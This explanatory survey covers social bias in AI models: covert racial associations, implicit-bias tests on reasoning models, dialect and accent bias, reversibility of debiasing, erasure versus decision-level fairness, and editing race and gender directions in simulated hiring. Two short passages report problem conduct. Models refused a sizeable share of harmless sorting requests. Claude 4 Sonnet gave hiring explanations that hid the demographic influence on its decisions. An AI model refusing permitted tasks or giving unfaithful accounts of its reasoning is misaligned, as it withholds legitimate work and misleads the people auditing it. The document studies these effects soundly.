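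To find out whether the model represented "black" and "white" as races or colors, the researchers tested the 8-billion-weight version. They took the vector for one of these words from an association prompt and inserted it into a new prompt, "What does [MASK] refer to? Choose one: race or color." They measured how much the vector raised the probability of each answer. The score below is the rise for "color" minus the rise for "race".

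| Source of the vector | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Association prompts with "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same prompts, clearly about colour | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| The same prompts with names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

Before the training, the model represented both meanings about equally. Afterwards, it treated the ambiguous words as colours and the names as racial. Sun and colleagues infer that the model's safeguards respond only when it represents race, and that avoiding the subject therefore makes its answers more biased.

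They tested this by strengthening the model's representation of race. Replacing the vectors for "black" and "white" with vectors from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the association score from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question gets an answer about race. For this they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 8, B and A together contain 0.4% as many numbers as W.

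Training the first 20 layers this way lowered the association score to 42.3%, and training only the last 12 lowered it to 58.7%. The next table shows the effects on other prompts.

| Layers trained | Biased answers to direct questions | Biased answers on BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| First 20 | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Last 12 | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
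| All 32 | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

When the last 12 layers or all layers were trained, the model often made a positive statement about the subject instead of answering the question, even when the context made the answer clear. The lower bias scores in these settings may partly reflect this failure to answer.

The main result may reveal little about how the trained model treats Black people. If the model takes "black" to be a colour, pairing it with "horrible" may express an old association with darkness. The result for names supports this reading. It also casts some doubt on Bai and colleagues' strongest racial result, which came from the words "black" and "white", while African names produced a much smaller bias. Sun and colleagues reply that they judge an association by how a reader could plausibly interpret it, regardless of what the model represents.

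The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Both interventions and the test with inserted vectors used the 8-billion-weight model, which had not learned to avoid overt bias: even after Meta's training, it gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct questions. For the larger model, which had learned to avoid it, the researchers report only examples from a different internal test, in which the model put its own vectors for "black" and "white" into words.

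### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which provides another opportunity to correct a stereotype through training. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used the length of this reasoning as psychologists use reaction times. They told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", or the reverse, and then gave it one name to sort. In their illustration, sorting "Steve" under "career" took 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, and sorting him under "family" took 192.

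They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings and 12,920 requests per model. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote significantly more in the counter-stereotypical condition in nine of the ten tests, by 53% on average, with differences of 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was significant in eight tests but smaller, from 0.12 to 0.72 standard deviations. The smaller open models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B showed the same general pattern.

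Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more when the instructions went against the usual association in the tests on flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and young and old people. On the race and gender tests, it wrote more when the instructions matched the stereotype, by 67 tokens in the test on careers and families. Its reasoning also often identified the test, mentioning the Implicit Association Test by its initials 1,672 times, compared with seven times for DeepSeek-R1. Lee and Lai attribute the reversal to Claude's safety training, but they also found that how often a model reasoned about bias did not explain which condition led it to write more.

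Claude refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of those refusals were in the stereotypical condition. o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of those refusals were in the counter-stereotypical condition. Safety training had apparently taught Claude to avoid sorting Black names with unpleasant words, and o3-mini to avoid sorting them with pleasant ones. The main analysis excludes all refusals, which were longer than ordinary answers.

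These results measure effort, and extra effort does not necessarily harm anyone. A model might check an instruction to file men under "family" more carefully simply because the instruction is unusual. The test also detects harmless knowledge, since every model took longer to sort flowers with unpleasant words. But it does show that training had not removed the associations from the models' processing.

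Studies conflict on whether reasoning makes a model's answers fairer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning reduced bias on association tests by up to 91%, but the effect varied by type of model and type of bias. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found implicit bias in all ten models they tested for use in medicine, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Reasoning did not significantly reduce this bias, and models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decisions. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reasoning model is less biased on an attribute such as race without testing it.

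### Other dialects and accents

The results for African-American English suggest that models avoid expressing prejudice when a prompt names a group but express it when the prompt does not, while German dialects show a different pattern. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, on seven regional varieties such as Bavarian and Low German. They measured bias both when a prompt names a dialect and when the text is written in it. According to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), the models associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and this bias grew when the prompt named the dialect. One plausible reason is that preference training has concentrated on race and gender, so naming a Bavarian speaker triggers a stereotype that the models have not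 been trained to suppress.

Comparing only African-American and standard American English also leaves open whether models react to race or to a dialect's low prestige. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University designed to separate the two. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties: standard American English, African-American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, using adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". Prestige is the more likely cause if models mark down Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English. If they mark down both, the writer's apparent origin matters as well.

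The researchers found that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. The experiment produced more than half a million scores, but the effective sample is much smaller because those scores come from only 1,040 sentences. Each sentence received at least 16 scores from every model in every setting, and those scores are not independent of one another.

Models that process speech can also respond differently to different accents, which a written transcript would hide. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) had three such models give advice to speakers with different accents, and used a language model to judge the replies. The judge rated the replies equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, but helpfulness varied more, so a uniformly polite tone can hide differences in the quality of the advice. For LFM2-Audio, average helpfulness was 0.59 points higher for speakers with a Southern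 British accent than for those with an Eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best advice overall, the largest gap between accents was 0.14 points.

The evidence for these differences is not strong. In another test, the judge picked the best and worst reply in each of 238 groups. Replies to Eastern European and Chinese speakers were picked as worst most often, but no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

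### From a base model to the models built on it

A company that builds a product usually starts from someone else's pretrained model, known as the base model, and trains it further for its own purpose. The comparisons above show that bias can survive this step. GPT-3.5 kept about the same covert associations with African-American English as GPT-3, and Llama 3 tended to pair "black" with negative words both before and after its further training.

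But further training does sometimes reduce bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about others, but only some of the fine-tuned and preference-trained models did.

Training can also push a model past neutral. Llama 3's score of 38.5% on prompts with names means it linked Black names with negative words less often than an unbiased model would. In the study by Gadhia and colleagues, the base OLMo 3 model already made too many of its invented workers women, and the fine-tuned version did so even more often.

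A vendor's report, *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), gives a recent example of inherited bias, though it concerns political restrictions, not a protected attribute. The report examined 17 small models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen, that decide which requests an AI system may answer. On 496 matched pairs of requests, most of the models rated the request about China 10 to 23 points out of 100 more worthy of restriction than the comparable one about somewhere else.

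Leybovich attributes the gap to Qwen, but later training seems to matter too. Two models built on the same 2-billion-weight version of Qwen had gaps of 1.3 and 11.0 points. Four vendors used the same 27-billion-weight version, and their models' gaps ranged from 10.1 to 23.1 points. Each model ran with its vendor's own instructions, which could also explain some of the variation. The company reports that in 16 of the models, a small update to the Qwen part removed 46% to 82% of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. It markets such updates, so other researchers would need to confirm the result.

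### Whether a removed bias can return

Further training may accidentally undo earlier debiasing. In the small invented model, training on direct questions left u at 0.6 and w at −1.2, so the association remained and a negative weight suppressed it. Suppose another developer then fine-tunes the model to answer "yes" to direct questions about opening hours and delivery times. These questions have nothing to do with the stereotype, so a is 0 and only w changes. By the time w has risen to 0, the model agrees with the stereotype 65% of the time again. If the first developer had reduced u to 0, the same training would have raised agreement only to 50%.

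To test whether debiasing removed an association or only suppressed it, researchers can train the debiased model a little further, on neutral text or a few biased examples, and give the same training to a model that never learned the association. If the bias appears much sooner in the debiased model, the association was still in its weights. A low score on a bias test straight after debiasing cannot show whether the association was removed or suppressed.

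LoRA fine-tuning and adversarial training are both known to be reversible to some degree. Anyone who has LoRA's separate matrices can subtract their product, BA, and recover the original model exactly, including its bias. In the hospital study by Liu and colleagues, some of the information about race that adversarial training had removed from a vector came back as training continued. This finding concerns the vector, not the model's answers.

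The experiments on Llama 3 suggest that a small amount of training might be enough to change a model's answers. If 431 examples can lower the association score from 97.3% to about 42%, a similar number of opposite examples might raise it again. Sun and colleagues did not report trying this. Their model had 8 billion weights, and the number of examples needed could be quite different for the much larger models companies now use.

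## Whether erasing the information makes decisions fairer

The chat models in the previous section could represent race and still answer most direct questions without prejudice. Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough. Some argue that erasing the protected attribute from the representation is the safe approach, because a decision cannot depend on information missing from its inputs. Others reply that a model can represent an attribute without using it, so engineers should measure the decisions and correct them directly.

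### What erasure guarantees

The argument for erasure is valid if nothing about the attribute remains, since every decision then satisfies demographic parity. Elazar and Goldberg also argued that complete erasure implies equalized odds on their balanced dataset of tweets. That doesn't follow, even if half of each group has a positive label. A model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for one group, and rates of 60% and 40% for the other, labels half of each group positive but violates equalized odds.

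Partial erasure guarantees much less. With two equally large groups, the difference in their rates of positive decisions can be at most twice the leakage, which is how far the best possible attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. The limit is 98 percentage points if that attacker is right 99% of the time, and 60 points if it is right 80% of the time. A classifier with a gap of 15 points is well within both limits, so reducing the attacker's accuracy from 99% to 80% could narrow its gap, widen it or leave it unchanged. Only an accuracy below 57.5% would guarantee a smaller gap. Chouldechova and Roth likewise wrote in 2018 that the benefits of fair representations depend critically on how fully a method removes the associations.

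The argument for correcting decisions directly is also valid, since a final layer can ignore information it receives. But the information stays in the vectors, and a classifier later trained on them may use it.

### Independence overall or within each label

Even complete erasure may be the wrong goal. If a disease is more common in one group, an accurate model will diagnose it more often in that group, which violates demographic parity. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two goals. A representation can be independent of the attribute overall, which implies demographic parity, or independent of it among people with the same label, which implies equalized odds.

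They trained models for both goals on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, using the normalizing flows of Balunović and colleagues. To make the groups' base rates differ more, they removed half the positive examples from one group. The table shows three of the results, with gaps between groups on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | Training | AUC on the task | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
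|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Independent overall | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Independent within labels | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| UCI Adult | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| UCI Adult | Independent overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| UCI Adult | Independent within labels | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
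| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Independent overall | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Independent within labels | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the Dutch data, a model that was nearly fair by equalized odds became very unfair by that measure when it achieved parity. The same thing happened to a lesser degree on three of the other four tabular datasets. But on both X-ray tasks, overall independence also reduced the equalized-odds gap. Erasure was also less complete on those tasks, where the best probe still had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier successes came from incomplete erasure, which reduced the model's reliance on the attribute without removing everything that correlates with it.

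Independence within labels also held up better than overall independence when base rates changed. In one test, the researchers trained models on data with equal base rates, then evaluated them on data where the rates differed more and more. The parity gap of the model trained for overall independence rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap of the model trained for independence within labels stayed between 0.03 and 0.05.

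This kind of independence has its own drawback. Suppose that among patients with a disease, most of the men are severely ill and most of the women mildly ill. To make the vectors of sick men and sick women indistinguishable, the encoder has to give some severely ill men the same vectors as mildly ill women. Those vectors would mislead a doctor who used them to decide whom to treat first.

### Changing the training instead of the representation

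Engineers can also leave the attribute in the representation and remove the correlation that makes it useful for prediction, for example by reweighting the training examples. In the skewed version of the tweets, the two common combinations of mood and dialect make up 40% each and the two rare ones 10% each. If each common example counts 0.625 times and each rare one 2.5 times, each combination has 25% of the total weight. Before reweighting, knowing the dialect changed the odds that a tweet was happy by a factor of 4. Afterwards it doesn't change them, so in a classifier like the one in the hiring example, the best weight for the dialect falls from ln 4 to 0.

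Another way is to optimise for the group that the model serves worst. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, solves

min over the model's weights, max over groups g: average loss in group g

Each training step multiplies a group's importance by e^(ηL), where L is its current loss and η is a step size, and then rescales the total to 1. If two groups start at 0.50 each and have losses of 0.7 and 0.3, one step with η = 1 changes their importance to 0.60 and 0.40. This reweighting can backfire if one group's labels are noisier, because training then concentrates on errors that no model can avoid.

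The option that takes the least compute is to freeze everything below the final layer and retrain only that layer on balanced data. The representation stays the same, but the final layer learns to give less weight to the parts that reveal the attribute.

### Leakage and error gaps on the same data

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared several of these approaches with erasure on the skewed tweets and the biographies. FairBatch changes how often training samples each group, and EOGLB reweights examples according to each group's loss. Gate gives the model the person's group as an extra input and balances the training data. The researchers' own contrastive method pushes apart the vectors of people in the same group, so that the groups mix, and pulls together the vectors of people with the same label. The gap in the table is the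 typical difference in true positive rates, and the attacker is a small neural network that predicts race or gender.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Tweets: attacker | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap | Biographies: attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 86.7% | 82.3% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
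| Three diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 | 78.8% | 81.9% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Contrastive | 75.8% | 11.9 | 54.2% | 82.1% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| FairBatch | 75.1% | 9.4 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| EOGLB | 75.2% | 9.9 | 85.7% | 81.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Gate | 76.2% | 9.9 | 100% | 83.7% | 9.6 | 100% |

On the tweets, FairBatch cut the gap by three-quarters, while the attacker did as well as before. Gate, which reveals the group completely, was the most accurate method on both datasets and among the fairest, although it requires each person's group at prediction time. The contrastive method removed the most information but did not reduce the gap on the biographies. Adversarial training was about as fair as the best reweighting, even though most of the leakage remained, as it had in the original experiment with diverse adversaries.

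Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between low leakage and small gaps, which was 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on the biographies. These figures depend heavily on the choice of methods. The researchers grouped the methods into five equally weighted families, one of which was Gate, a method that leaks everything by design. They also chose each method's settings for accuracy and small gaps, not low leakage. The individual rows are better evidence. They show that a model can become much fairer without losing any information about the group, and that losing a lot of it does not always make the model fairer.

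These results agree with earlier results on word vectors in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. Similarly, in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026), recommender models that leaked the same amount of demographic information differed in how fair their recommendations were.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied what happens when someone reuses an apparently fair model. They debiased a set of biographies in different ways and fine-tuned the transformer RoBERTa on each version. They then froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer on the original, biased data. They measured how easily a probe could extract gender by compression, the factor by which the model's vectors shorten a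 coded list of everyone's gender. The bias columns give the correlation between the share of women in a profession and how much more often the model recognizes that profession for women than for men.

| Training data | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
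| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding examples produced the fairest predictions, but the vectors still contained almost as much gender information as before, and retraining the last layer on biased data brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues call this debiasing superficial, which is too strong for some of their other measures. One compares how often men and women with the same predicted profession actually hold it. The model's bias score on that measure fell from 9.45 to 1.22 and rose only to 1.32 after retraining.

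The same experiment supports last-layer training as a way to reduce bias. When the researchers froze the pretrained RoBERTa, leaving its representations unchanged, and trained only a classifier on the balanced biographies, the correlation was 0.15, even lower than after fine-tuning the whole model on balanced data. How well leakage predicted bias also depended on the task. Across models that resolve pronouns, compression explained 82% of the variation in the main bias measure, but for the biographies it explained at most 35% of the variation in any bias measure before retraining.

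Editing a representation can still work if the model's decisions depend on the edited part. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that an LSTM language model stored gender in a small part of its input word vectors, and that changing the bias there changed the bias in a later task.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images provide a harder test, because disease really does differ between groups and an error can delay treatment. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a linear probe on a model's vectors predicted sex, age and race from chest X-rays better than experienced radiologists. Some of this information may come from proxies. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction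 of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart but race much less accurately, and the race predictions apparently relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that encode more demographic information are less fair. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and compared how often each group suffered the more dangerous error, such as a missed disease or an ill patient called healthy. The more accurately a probe could predict age from a model's encoding, the larger the model's gap between age groups tended to be when it decided whether an X-ray was normal (a correlation of 0.82). For the gap between sexes in detecting collapsed lungs, the correlation with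 how well a probe could predict sex was 0.59. A common cause could explain this, since training that leads a model to rely on age would increase both how strongly it encodes age and its gap between age groups.

They also compared ordinary training with resampling, GroupDRO and adversarial removal. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and adversarial removal both closed that gap with similar overall performance. But some of the fairer models gave less reliable probabilities, and how well their predicted risks matched the actual ones differed more between groups.

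The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Another model, trained on Californian X-rays, wrongly classified ill patients as healthy at almost the same rate for men and women in California. In Boston, that error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

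When the researchers chose the Boston model that encoded the least demographic information instead of the one with the smallest gap, the average gap in the new hospitals was smaller. Adversarial removal also gave the fairest results there on average. These results are the best evidence in the medical studies for reducing leakage even when the decisions already look fair. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the strength of this evidence, because the comparison covers 42 overlapping settings and the researchers appear to have run the test on 1,000 resamples of them.

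More recent work distinguishes between encoding an attribute and using it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took vectors from frozen models and subtracted the part that a linear regression could predict from one attribute. They then retrained a linear classifier for each of ten X-ray findings and recorded how much its AUC fell.

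| Attribute | AUC for predicting it from the vectors | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the vectors, but the classifiers hardly depended on it. How much a classifier depended on an attribute was determined mainly by how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding in the patient data. Removing race from the vectors barely changed the difference in AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing information about heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, which correlate with race, increased the difference to 0.079. Kim and colleagues think the difference comes from how often and in what form the findings occur in each group, along with chance variation in the smaller groups. However, their edit was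 linear, and a neural network could still predict race from the edited vectors with an AUC of 0.91.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a case where linear erasure did help. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the vectors of two models, then trained small neural networks on the result. With the original BiomedCLIP vectors, the rate at which the networks called ill patients healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. After erasure, the gap was 5.4 points and AUC was about 0.02 lower. With the other model, RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 points to 10.1. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap reversed, from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them. The racial gaps did not clearly change. These figures come from three training runs, and the researchers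 had included the test patients when they computed the erasure.

The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different gaps. Suppose a model gives each patient a score for looking healthy and classifies everyone above 0 as healthy. If it adds 1 to every young patient's score because young people are usually healthy, it will classify more ill young patients as healthy. Erasing age removes the extra 1 and prevents those errors. But it doesn't change the order of the young patients' scores, so the AUC among young patients stays the same. Erasure could therefore fix the gap Askari and Golnari measured but not the kind Kim and colleagues measured.

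### Editing race and gender during simulated hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited language models as the models screened job applicants. The models read real résumés, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

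With short prompts, these instructions kept the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates below 2% in all four open models shown. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture brought the bias back. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6% to 9% in the same setting. The bias consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

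The models' explanations did not reveal that demographic signals had influenced their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An auditor would have had to compare the decisions to detect the influence.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks computed the difference between the average vectors for the two groups in each layer, using a separate set of artificial prompts. They rescaled this difference to get a direction u of length 1, then replaced every vector v with

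v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages were 3 and 1, every edited vector would have the value 2 along u. The simpler projection would set that value to 0, which may be far from anything the later layers normally receive. In early trials, it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers edited race and gender at every word and in every layer.

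The edit reduced the gaps in all the tested settings to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The side effects were small for most models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, a model's average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also worked when the models could infer race from a proxy. When the researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Editing with directions computed from prompts with explicit names and pronouns greatly reduced this gap. Editing does not always generalise this well. Karvonen and Marks cite another 2025 paper, by Nguyen and Tan, in which erasing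 race from smaller models removed about half of the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompts changed.

Hiring suited this method because the résumés in each comparison were identical apart from the demographic signal. Any consistent gap had to come from the model's response to that signal, so blocking the response could remove the gap. In the X-ray studies, the patients also differed in their illnesses, and erasing information about race could not remove those differences.

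Karvonen and Marks showed that the edit changed the decisions, but they did not test whether an attacker could still predict race or gender from the edited vectors, so the information may still have been there. They could not check equalized odds because they had no record of which applicants would have done the job well. They could apply the edit only to the open models, not to the three commercial ones, because it needs access to a model's internal vectors.
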